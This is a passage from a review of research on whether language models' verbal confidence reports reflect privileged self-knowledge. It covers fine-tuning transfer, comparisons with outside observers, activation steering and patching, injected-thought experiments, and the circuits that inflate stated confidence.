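Li and colleagues trained their models only on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, then tested them on four other sets covering school maths, trivia, common misconceptions and questions that require a strategy. Llama's AUROC on the maths problems rose from 0.50 to 0.70. This seems to directly challenge Yax and colleagues' finding that their models' confidence tracked accuracy only near the training data.

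The results are compatible because the two papers measure different things. A model that reports only its own consistency will have a higher AUROC in any subject where its consistent answers are mostly right. Li and colleagues count that improvement as successful generalisation, though a model whose AUROC rises from chance to 0.70 can still make many confident mistakes. Yax and colleagues ask whether the model also gives low confidence to consistent answers that are wrong, and far from the training data it mostly doesn't.

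The benefit also varied a lot. Ministral 8B improved on three of the four new sets, but its AUROC on the strategy questions stayed at 0.51. When Steyvers and colleagues trained models on comparisons from a single subject, the models improved little or not at all on other subjects, and those trained on trivia became worse at comparing maths problems.

Park and colleagues tested their trivia-trained models on three more sets of factual questions. For the 1.5B model, type 2 d' rose from 0.30 to 1.12 on FreebaseQA, from 0.19 to 0.79 on Natural Questions and from 0.39 to 0.66 on WebQuestions. The gains were smaller in other languages, with d' rising from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese, from 0.27 to 0.42 in Korean and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish. After training, the model answered only 2% to 8% of the questions in these languages correctly, so there were few right answers to distinguish from wrong ones.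 Park and colleagues present the new sets as a check on habits specific to one collection of questions, such as claiming to know about actors but not about history. The sets are a good check on such habits, but a weaker check on whether the model relies on a general sense of which facts are obscure.

Wang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning gave robust performance on questions unlike those in training, but their averages are less clear. When they trained Qwen3-4B to state a plain percentage, ECE fell on both multiple-choice and open questions. AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.74 on the open questions but fell from 0.66 to 0.62 on the multiple-choice ones. When they instead asked the model to divide its confidence among all the possible answers, multiple-choice AUROC did not fall and was 0.71 after training. The multiple-choice average combines MedQA (medical exam questions) with MMLU-Pro,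 which they treat as outside the training distribution, so it does not measure transfer alone.

### New ways of expressing confidence

Li and colleagues trained their models to state their confidence as a percentage, then asked them to rate it "high", "medium" or "low" instead. The table gives the average AUROC on the four question sets that were not in the training data.

| Model | Percentages, before | Percentages, after | Words, before | Words, after |
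|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Most of the improvement carried over. Llama also improved when the researchers asked it to express uncertainty in its own words and used GPT-4o to convert phrases such as "I'm fairly certain" into percentages. So the training did more than attach particular numbers to particular kinds of question. But these phrases, like "I don't know", already had a meaning for the models, which makes this an easier test than one using an arbitrary symbol.

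Timing is a plausible reason why this transfer succeeded when the transfer between ratings and comparisons failed. The models that Li and colleagues trained gave both percentages and words with or after an answer. Park and colleagues trained their models to say whether they knew an answer before giving one, and "I don't know" also replaces an answer that the model has not yet given. In both cases, the new response came at the same stage as the old one. Only Steyvers and colleagues moved the response from after the answer to before it.

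This explanation is a guess from three studies that also differ in their models, questions and training methods. Keeping the timing constant is evidently not enough for transfer, since PPO's small gains did not carry over to the "I don't know" format. The explanation would be easy to test by training a model to rate its confidence before it answers, then having it compare pairs of questions from the same subjects. If the comparisons improved, that would suggest the earlier failure had more to do with when a signal becomes available than with whether the two tasks share one.

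## Comparing a model's self-reports with outside predictions

Training can make a model's confidence reports more accurate without making them depend on information that outside observers lack. To test whether a model has privileged access to such information, researchers have an observer predict which questions the model will get wrong, then compare those predictions with the model's own reports. The observer can be a simple classifier that sees only the question, or another language model. If the observer predicts the errors as well as the model does, the reports give no evidence of privileged access.

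An observer can pick up cues that nobody thought to measure, whereas statistical controls like those in Ackerman's Delegate Game cover only measured cues. If researchers also train the observer on the model's past results, it gains much of the information the model has about its own track record. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes the question of whether models have privileged access as debated, and takes no side on models not fine-tuned for introspection.

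### Two models and 160 questions

Suppose models A and B each get 80 of 160 questions right. Before answering each question, A says whether it expects to be right. The table shows two patterns A's replies might follow.

| Which model is right | Questions | A says "yes" (shared signal) | A says "yes" (own signal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Only A | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Only B | 40 | 20 | 10 |
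| Neither | 40 | 0 | 10 |

With the shared signal, A says "yes" to 60 of the 80 questions it gets right and to 20 of the 80 it gets wrong, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. But it also says "yes" to 60 of the questions B gets right and to 20 of those B gets wrong, so its confidence predicts B's errors exactly as well as its own. If B's replies follow the same pattern, each model's confidence predicts both models' errors equally well.

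If A uses its own signal, its reports again have an AUROC of 0.75 for its own answers. For B's answers, the AUROC drops to 0.50 because A's reports are "yes" for 40 of the questions B gets right and 40 of those B gets wrong. A researcher who tested the reports only against A's answers could not tell the two patterns apart.

The second pattern could still come from track-record knowledge, which an observer trained on A's results would expose.

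### Twenty models judging what they know

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, compared 20 models in this way, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They say a model has individuated metacognition if it can assess its own capabilities question by question, without using them, in a way that is specific to that model and goes beyond what a signal shared across models explains. They used 421 to 1,000 items from each of six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, academic subjects, law, two levels of competition maths and scientific programming. For each item, they asked the model a yes-or-no question about whether it could answer correctly without some extra help, such as the Wikipedia passage the item was based on.

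Moran and Whiting then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden scales that could explain how the models' replies vary together. Raw agreement is misleading here because some models say yes far more often than others. Suppose one model says yes to the 80% of questions that look easiest and another only to the easiest 20%. They rank the questions identically, but they disagree on 60% of them, and the ordinary correlation between their replies is 0.25. The researchers therefore used the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that a model says yes when a normally distributed signal exceeds that model's threshold, and it estimates the correlation between the models' signals, which is 1 in this example.

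A single factor accounted for 55% of the variation on the general-knowledge questions and 48% on the academic ones. Moran and Whiting conclude that on factual questions the models share one sense of difficulty and differ mainly in their thresholds. The law questions fit this description less well, since the first factor accounted for 36% and the second for 31%. On most of the maths and programming questions, the data did not fit the assumption of normally distributed signals, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

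The variation outside the main factor could be noise or knowledge specific to each model. Moran and Whiting tested whether, when two models gave different replies to a question, the more confident model was more often right. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1. If models A and B above replied independently within each row of the table, the shared pattern would score 0 and the other pattern about 0.46. The actual averages were 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for olympiad maths and 0.072 for the easier competition maths.

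Even these small values may overstate the models' self-knowledge. A strong model that usually predicts it will be right will score above zero against a weak one that usually predicts it will be wrong, even if neither model's predictions distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the score fell to zero on every benchmark except the easier competition maths.

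That exception came from pairs in which only one model had been trained in step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting's definition excludes this, since they want models to judge a capability without using it. Self-monitoring has a broader meaning here, and could include a model trying a problem and basing its confidence on how the attempt went.

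### How the choice of observer changes the result

For each benchmark, Moran and Whiting also asked one or two typical models the confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as a graded confidence score. They compared this score with the average reply of all the models. They also trained a simple classifier on the typical model's results, using only 19 surface features of the question, such as its length. The table gives the AUROC of each for predicting whether the model answers correctly.

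| Model and questions | Its own replies | Average of all models | Question features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general knowledge | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, general knowledge | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, academic subjects | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, competition maths | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1, olympiad maths | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, scientific programming | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
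| Gemini 2.0 Flash, law | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Compared with the classifier alone, GPT-4o would seem to have privileged access on general knowledge, scoring 0.73 against the classifier's 0.50. That apparent advantage disappears once the comparison includes the other models' replies. When the outside observer is weak, ordinary knowledge of which facts are obscure can look like privileged access.

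The average has a statistical advantage, though, because combining 20 models cancels much of the noise in each. It could predict better than GPT-4o's own replies even if those replies contained private information. A fairer test would measure whether GPT-4o's replies improve on a prediction made from the average alone.

Another difficulty is that models trained on similar text tend to fail on the same questions. One factor accounted for about 68% of the variation in which general-knowledge questions the 20 models got right. If all of them missed the same questions, a model that monitored itself perfectly would also predict the other models' errors perfectly, so comparing it with them could not detect its self-monitoring. Kendall's tau partly avoids this problem because it depends on questions where the models differ, but similar models differ on few questions.

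Similar failures probably don't explain the whole result. On the general-knowledge questions, the correlation between the main confidence factor and the main performance factor fell from 0.59 to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed. Some of that drop is expected, because removing the easiest and hardest questions tends to weaken any correlation. Still, if the models' confidence had been based on accurate signals that happened to coincide, it should have predicted performance on the remaining questions better than it did.

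The results apply only to a coarse form of verbal confidence. In the main analysis, each model gave one yes or no per question at temperature zero, so two models with quite different degrees of confidence could both say yes. The models also gave these replies before answering the question, which would miss a signal that appears only with the answer. A bare yes or no also seems to leave out information contained in the models' own text. On the law questions, a classifier that read the question and the reasoning Gemini wrote before its judgement reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.47 for Gemini's replies.

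### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the comparison between self-prediction and prediction by another model in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about their behaviour rather than their accuracy. For example, a model had to give the second character of the reply it would write if asked to complete a sentence about the summits of a certain mountain. If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer was "u".

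Binder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own behaviour, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same kind and number of facts about Llama. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

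Researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how its behaviour had changed. On prompts where its answers were now different, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If GPT-4o had relied on a fixed, stored description of itself, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

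The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves by working out the reply they would give and then reading off its second character. They propose that confidence could work similarly, with the model computing probabilities for its possible answers and turning them into a phrase such as "I'm 80% confident". If so, reporting confidence would be first-order self-monitoring.

But the advantage disappeared on the behaviour closest to confidence. Asked to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Models also failed to predict features of long replies, which a network could hardly simulate before writing anything. For confidence itself, Binder and colleagues cite a comparison by Kadavath's group, which used models at the level of GPT-3, and describe the results as mixed but generally positive.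 Those models were trained to predict their own knowledge, which may partly explain why Moran and Whiting found so much less.

### Observers that resemble the model

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each could have an advantage in predicting its own behaviour because a model is always most similar to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a self-report should have to beat the prediction of a nearly identical model.

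The researchers tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training. In the first experiment, they measured how much more probability a model assigned to one sentence than to another, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it. They then asked the model which sentence was better. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match another model's, even after accounting for how similar the two models' probabilities are.

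The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and on average it was only 0.03 higher than the correlation with an unrelated model's probabilities. A second experiment, on which word best continues a text, also found no advantage for the model itself.

The near-identical models may be too strict a control. Their probabilities agreed so closely that even perfect access to its own state would have given a model little advantage. The unrelated models left much more room for an advantage, so their result is stronger evidence against self-monitoring. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better, and their study tested grammar rather than confidence.

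An observer with an exact copy of the model could run it on every question and see which ones it gets wrong. No self-report could beat this observer's predictions, but their accuracy would come from having the copy and would not show how the model produces its reports.

One solution is to limit the observer's resources. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a self-report as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The paper replies to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025), which requires only that an internal state cause an accurate report about it. Under that looser definition, a person would be introspecting if they read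 a thermometer that took their temperature overnight and concluded that they had a fever.

Comşa and Shanahan's example was a model that wrote a sentence and then judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated the task with four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and no better than chance at either. The task illustrates the definition well but is a poor test for introspection, because temperature acts on the network's output and a model can infer it only from the words chosen.

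Under this rule, a self-report passes if an observer could not learn as much with the same amount of computation or less. The rule gives sensible results for confidence reports. An observer could ask a model the same question ten times and measure how consistent its answers are, but that takes roughly ten times the computation, so a single report that was just as informative would pass. If the developer publishes token probabilities, however, an observer can read them off the model's answer with almost no extra computation, and the report would pass only if it added information to them. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on what its developer discloses, so the rule is better suited to deciding whether a report is useful than to finding out where it comes from.

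### Labels taken from a model's own activations

Researchers can also ask a model about its activations directly. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, in which people learn to recognise or control a readout of their own brain activity. The researchers showed a model short sentences describing actions, some of them unethical, and measured its activations along a chosen direction. They gave each sentence one of two labels, depending on whether its value was high or low. After seeing labelled examples in the prompt, the model predicted the labels of new sentences better than chance.

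Singh and colleagues object that a model could learn the labels from the sentences themselves. Some of the directions came from a classifier that separates ethical from unethical actions, so a model could predict those labels by judging the ethics of each sentence. When they shuffled the ethical labels before training this classifier, the resulting direction no longer tracked ethics, and the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label. Ji-An and colleagues had found other directions without using ethical labels. For these, a classifier that saw only the input representations of the words, before the network had processed them, matched or exceeded the models' accuracy with the same number of examples.

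Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, a prompt contradicted something the model knew, for instance by saying that a man worked in London when he had worked in Paris. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly each answer showed up in the model's activations, sorted the strengths into three classes, and had the model predict the class. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only two names from each item, such as the man's name and "London". The table gives accuracy at predicting the class for each of the two answers.

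| | Llama 3 70B, known answer | Llama 3 70B, asserted answer | Gemma 3 27B, known answer | Gemma 3 27B, asserted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier that sees two names | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

The classifier learned from 450 items and the models from only 30 examples in the prompt. The comparison is uneven, but it still shows that the names alone contain enough information to reach the models' scores, perhaps because famous names behave differently from obscure ones.

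Singh and colleagues do not claim that every experiment of this kind must fail. The shuffled labels are also weaker evidence about confidence than about introspection in general. A meaningless direction is of little use to the network, whereas a confidence signal could help it decide whether to answer, so a model might be able to report its confidence but not the meaningless direction. Ji-An and colleagues list confidence judgements among the tasks they have not yet tried.

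### Injected thoughts and misleading prompts

A third kind of experiment changes the model's activations, so cues in the question can't explain its report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they noticed anything. On some trials, Lindsey added a pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of injections across many concepts and almost never reported one that had not happened, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). An observer who read the prompt could not have known which trials had an injection.

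Singh and colleagues accept that this shows privileged access, but dispute what the models detected. The model's state was also unusual on every trial with an injection, so a model that reacts to anything unusual would give the same replies. They therefore added trials with no injection but a misleading prompt, such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept.

Several open models confused injections with misleading prompts. When Gemma 3 27B could choose only between "injection" and "no injection", it reported an injection on 11% of trials with an injection, 49% of trials with a misleading prompt and none of the trials with neither. Singh and colleagues then added a third option that let models identify the prompt as the cause. Llama 3.1 70B replied as follows with one wording of the instructions.

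| What the researchers did | "Injection" | "Misleading prompt" | "Nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected a concept | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Added a misleading prompt | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| Nothing | 12% | 22% | 66% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because Llama attributed injections to the prompt about as often as it identified them. The failure was only partial, since Llama said "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a misleading prompt, although the researchers had searched for the injection settings it detected best. With their main wording, Llama performed near chance. Claude might distinguish injections from misleading prompts better, but the researchers could not test it because outsiders cannot alter its activations.

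Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, models detect that something is wrong but can't reliably name the injected concept, and often guess a common word instead.

A general alarm of this sort would be weak evidence that models inspect their own thoughts, but its lack of specificity matters less for confidence reports. If errors are more common in unusual states, a model can usefully lower its confidence whenever its state is unusual, without distinguishing a researcher's intervention from a strange prompt. None of these injection experiments measured whether errors are more common in unusual states.

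### When the observer does as well as the model

A confidence report can come from self-monitoring and still add nothing to an observer's prediction. Suppose a student feels unsure about exactly the questions her teacher expects her to miss. Her doubts come from her own trouble remembering the answers, but someone who already knows the teacher's predictions learns nothing from those doubts. Models A and B could produce the shared pattern this way if each read its own answer probabilities and those probabilities were spread across several answers on the same obscure questions.

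When the observer's predictions tie with the model's confidence reports, a user can rely on the observer alone to decide which answers to check. But a researcher studying what the reports depend on learns only that these questions could not separate the model's state from public cues.

Researchers might extend the test with invented people by making two copies of one model and teaching each copy a different, randomly chosen half of the birthplaces. The copies would share nearly everything else, including their sense of which questions look hard, but they would fail on different questions. If each copy's confidence predicted its own errors much better than the other copy's errors, neither shared difficulty nor a difference in general ability could explain the gap. Evidence of self-monitoring would still have to come from the birthplaces that each copy had been taught.

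## Interventions on the confidence signal inside a model

Even when an outside observer predicts a model's errors as well as the model does, the model's confidence reports could still depend on its internal state. Researchers can test this by changing that state directly while keeping the question and answer the same. If the stated confidence then changes, it must depend on the altered state, because the text the model is judging is the same. It is harder to determine what that state represents.

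A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens that go through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Layers can also use information from earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention, but never from later ones. An intervention therefore takes place at a specific token and layer.

Steering adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations at a particular location in the model. Patching replaces those activations with ones from another run. Ablation replaces them with an average over many runs, which removes information specific to the current question. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers, only read the activations, so they can find information that the model never uses. For example, Kumaran and colleagues could read Gemma's confidence from several tokens where steering had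 no effect on that confidence.

### Stored confidence and confidence on request

The experiments compare two accounts of verbal confidence. In the first, the model computes its confidence only when someone asks for it, using the question and answer. In the second, the model evaluates its answer automatically, stores the result and retrieves it when asked.

Gemma 3 27B first answered trivia questions, getting 77% right. A second prompt repeated each question with the model's answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:". The line break comes before the request, so the model's activations there can't depend on the request. If changing those activations alters the rating, the model had information about confidence before the request.

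To find a direction for steering, the researchers averaged the activations from 25 trials rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average from 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled it to 3% of the usual size of the activations and applied

new activations = old activations + α × direction

with α at 2 or 5 to raise confidence, and the same direction reversed to lower it. For patching, they first replaced the answer with an uninformative average, which sent confidence to the lowest class, and then restored the original activations at a single token and layer. They also ran the swaps between trials described at the start of the report. Gemma has 62 layers.

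| Intervention | Line break after the answer | Next token (control) | Final colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Moves the rating, most at layers 21–25 | No effect | Moves the rating, most at layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Restores 24% of the lost confidence at layer 25 | Restores none | Restores nearly all of it in late layers |
| Ablation | Partly disrupts the rating, most at layer 25 | No effect | Partly disrupts the rating after layer 30 |
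| Swapping | Moves the rating towards the other trial's, most at layer 26 | No effect | The same, in later layers |

The near-complete recovery at the colon is expected, since the network produces the rating from the activations there. The effects at the line break are more informative because they appear in earlier layers, as they should if the model stores confidence at the line break and then passes it on.

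Steering, patching and ablation at the control token disturbed activations about as much as at the line break but didn't change the rating, which rules out general damage as an explanation. Kumaran and colleagues also argue that the disturbances stayed within natural variation, but their own figures show that the stronger steering took activations slightly outside the range that covers 90% of natural differences between trials.

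The paper discloses that its authors all work for Gemma's developer. Gemma's weights are public, so others can repeat the experiments. The paper also reports the same general pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, though steering had less effect there.

### The route from answer to report

The researchers next blocked attention between particular tokens, 12 layers at a time, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking its attention to the control token. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, and the effect was largest at layers 22–28, before the layers where the colon attends to the line break.

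So in the short prompt, at least some of the information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. In the longer prompt, however, stopping the colon from attending to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the hundred or more tokens between them had already relayed the information. When the researchers stopped every later token from attending to the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When only the line break could attend to it, 40% changed.

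The line break therefore carries much of the information, but other tokens carry some too. Some of that could be confidence computed on request, because the tokens of the request come after the answer and can attend to it directly, even when the final colon is blocked. Kumaran and colleagues call stored confidence the dominant pathway, though not the only one. The evidence that it contributes is strong, but "dominant" is harder to justify because restoring the line break recovers only a quarter of the lost confidence. That figure probably understates the line break's share, since the damaged answer was still affecting every other token during the test.

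### What the stored state contains

The simplest source for the stored confidence would be a first-order readout of token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways, including their average, lowest value and spread. Together, these measures explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. Activations at the line break explained a further 38 percentage points.

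Gemma's ratings of the same answers under a slightly different prompt put the 90% in context. One set of ratings explained only 40% of the variance in the other. Much of the variance therefore depends on the prompt, and no stable evaluation of the answer could explain that part.

The additional 38 points measure how well the activations predict Gemma's stated confidence. The researchers interpret them as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, but Gemma's ratings were no better at identifying right answers than the average token probability was (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). In Kumaran's later study of other models, the part of verbal confidence that token probability couldn't predict was unrelated to correctness. The extra component could be a better evaluation on some questions or a habit of sounding surer about certain kinds of answer. Output consistency is another possible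 first-order source, which token probability can miss when a model spreads its probability over many wordings of one answer.

An estimate of the question's difficulty could already be present at the colon just before the answer, because the colon comes after the whole question. Probes at that colon explained only about 20% of the variance in verbal confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break in the same analysis. Steering, patching and ablation at the colon had no effect on the rating. This is fairly good evidence that Gemma doesn't just estimate how hard the question looks and repeat that estimate later. It doesn't rule out the use of public cues in the answer, such as an obscure name, which only become available once the answer has been written.

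Kumaran and colleagues take the lack of effect at the colon before the answer as support for a second-order account, because that colon helps produce the answer but not the rating. The results in their other paper, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, seem to count against that account. In that study, activations just before the answer contained a richer confidence signal than token probabilities or verbal ratings revealed, and steering those activations changed how often Gemma declined to answer.

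The two results are compatible. In the abstention experiment, Gemma chose among four visible options and a fifth for declining, so whatever determined the choice had to be present before it replied. A rating given after the answer can use information that arrives later. The researchers built the steering direction from trials where the best answer had a large or small lead over the option to decline, so adding it should shift probability between answering and declining, whether or not the direction represents the chance of being right.

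### When the model writes out its reasoning

In the main experiments, Gemma had to give its rating without any reasoning. Because people often use models that write out their reasoning, the researchers also tested Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral with 24 billion weights. It reasoned at length about each trivia question before answering. The researchers then showed it the reasoning and the answer, and asked for an immediate rating.

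In Magistral, patching and swapping at the line break worked much as they had in Gemma, but ablation there had no more effect than ablation at the control token. Probes showed that information about confidence built up during the written reasoning and was about as strong at the last token of the reasoning as at the line break. This suggests that Magistral could still give the same rating after the ablation because it had other copies of the information.

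This makes the stored signal more robust but harder to interpret. The researchers had checked that Gemma's short answers contained no hedging, but written reasoning often contains it. If the signal summarises visible doubts such as "this may be wrong", it draws on information any reader could use. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left few low-confidence trials.

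### Someone else's answer

The stored evaluation may be unrelated to whether the answer was the model's own. A language model with fixed weights computes its activations from its input text, and in the rating stage that text included Gemma's answer. If another system had written the same answer and the prompt were otherwise identical, the activations at the line break would be the same. The only thing that identified the answer as Gemma's was a sentence in the prompt saying that Gemma had given it earlier.

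Judging whether "Chicago" is a good answer to a question about David Soul could then be an ordinary reading task. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about sentiment analysis, where a model uses its internal states to classify a sentence but nobody concludes that it is introspecting. They compare real introspection to reflection in programming, which lets a program obtain descriptions of its own values as well as use them. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments don't require the model to obtain such descriptions. The evaluation could still count as first-order self-monitoring if it depends on how strongly the model itself favours the answer, since that preference is part of its present state.

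An experiment by Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, comes close to testing this. Small versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, with three billion weights each, answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers took wrong answers, replaced each with the correct one as though the model had given it, and measured the change in

gap = average score of high figures − average score of low figures

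The scores are the numbers the network assigns to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. High confidence figures run from 70 to 99 and low ones from 0 to 30. The more the scores for high figures exceed those for low ones, the stronger the model's tendency to report high confidence.

They concentrated on cases where the correct answer made this gap fall sharply. For Qwen, they also tried other replacements in these cases. In one of them, Qwen had said that Henry Feilden was an architect, when he was a politician.

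| Replacement | Example | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "politician" | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | "political leader" | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | "board game" | −8.68 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the parts of the network involved respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. This result is partly due to their choice of cases, because they selected ones where the correct answer lowered the model's confidence. A model that had firmly learned the answer "architect" would also rate every alternative lower, even if it monitored itself well. In other cases, which the researchers set aside, the correct answer raised confidence, and different parts of the network were responsible.

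The answer in the last row, "board game", isn't an occupation at all, so if Qwen were evaluating how well the answer fits the question, it should have lowered the gap much more than "priest" did. It lowered the gap by only about one point more. In these cases, Qwen seems to detect mainly whether the answer is the one it would have given. An observer who saw only the question wouldn't know that, so this might even count as privileged access. It would help little in ordinary use, though, where the answer is nearly always the model's own.

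This model is much smaller than Gemma, and the cases are unusual by design. Researchers could test Gemma directly by presenting each answer both as its own and as another system's, and measuring whether the state at the line break or the rating changes. They would also need answers that Gemma assigns high probability to but did not give, to distinguish a good fit from mere recognition.

### Turning down inflated confidence

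Zhao and colleagues used the same selected cases to find what produces the inflated ratings. They estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the gap. Keeping only the top 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, preserved roughly 70% or more of the gap. As they kept more connections, the share levelled off above 85%. Removing the top 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap.

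Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and they acted on the last token before the rating. Within each model, mostly the same components mattered for obscure facts, search queries and academic questions. This overlap fits a general tendency to write high figures better than it fits a separate estimate for each subject. The findings are also compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' results, because Zhao and colleagues examined the final stage, where a model turns whatever it has stored into a figure.

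The researchers then steered the ten most important components to lower confidence. Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.57 to 0.02 on obscure facts, and Qwen's fell from 0.28 to 0.19 on academic questions.

A model can become better calibrated without getting better at recognising its errors. Zhao and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Qwen got 62.5% of the academic questions right, so reporting 62.5% confidence every time would give a Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. Steering reduced the inflation in Qwen's confidence, but its best score afterwards was 0.263, still worse than the score from a constant 62.5%.

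Llama's results on obscure facts suggest that stronger steering can also remove useful information. When the researchers increased the strength from 0.5 to 0.6, ECE improved from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so discrimination almost certainly fell. A standard statistical correction to the stated confidence figures achieved an ECE of 0.008 without changing the network, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim to beat such corrections. Their experiment establishes that specific components raise the model's stated confidence, which is useful to know even though the improvement in calibration is little evidence for or against self-monitoring.

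### Being right and sounding sure

If models contain a signal that tracks whether they are right, their confidence reports might be poor because they come from a separate signal. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for both signals in versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with seven or eight billion weights. They had each model attempt every question 50 times and trained a probe to predict how often the model was right. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

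In Qwen, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical).

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles. Miao and Ungar ran a better test by deleting ten directions that carried information about one quantity and measuring how well they could still predict the other. After they deleted the accuracy directions, the prediction of stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its strength. After they deleted the stated confidence directions, the prediction of accuracy kept 72% to 96%. This suggests that the two signals are largely but not completely separate.

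The degree of separation also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar found the directions by subtracting averages, much as Kumaran and colleagues had, the similarity rose to 0.26 with the same rating-only prompt. It fell as low as −0.63 with a prompt that called for both a confidence rating and a solution, meaning that the direction for high stated confidence pointed away from the direction for being right. They call this "reasoning contamination". But the prompt called for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The later reasoning therefore couldn't have changed the state, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

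Steering along the direction for stated confidence changed the ratings substantially. Mistral's average confidence on maths problems was 65% without steering, 23% when steered strongly down and 99% when steered strongly up. The model only gave ratings in this test, so steering couldn't affect its answers. When it also had to solve the problems, stronger steering made its answers less accurate. A probe may be able to tell the two signals apart, but steering one still damaged the work that depends on the other.

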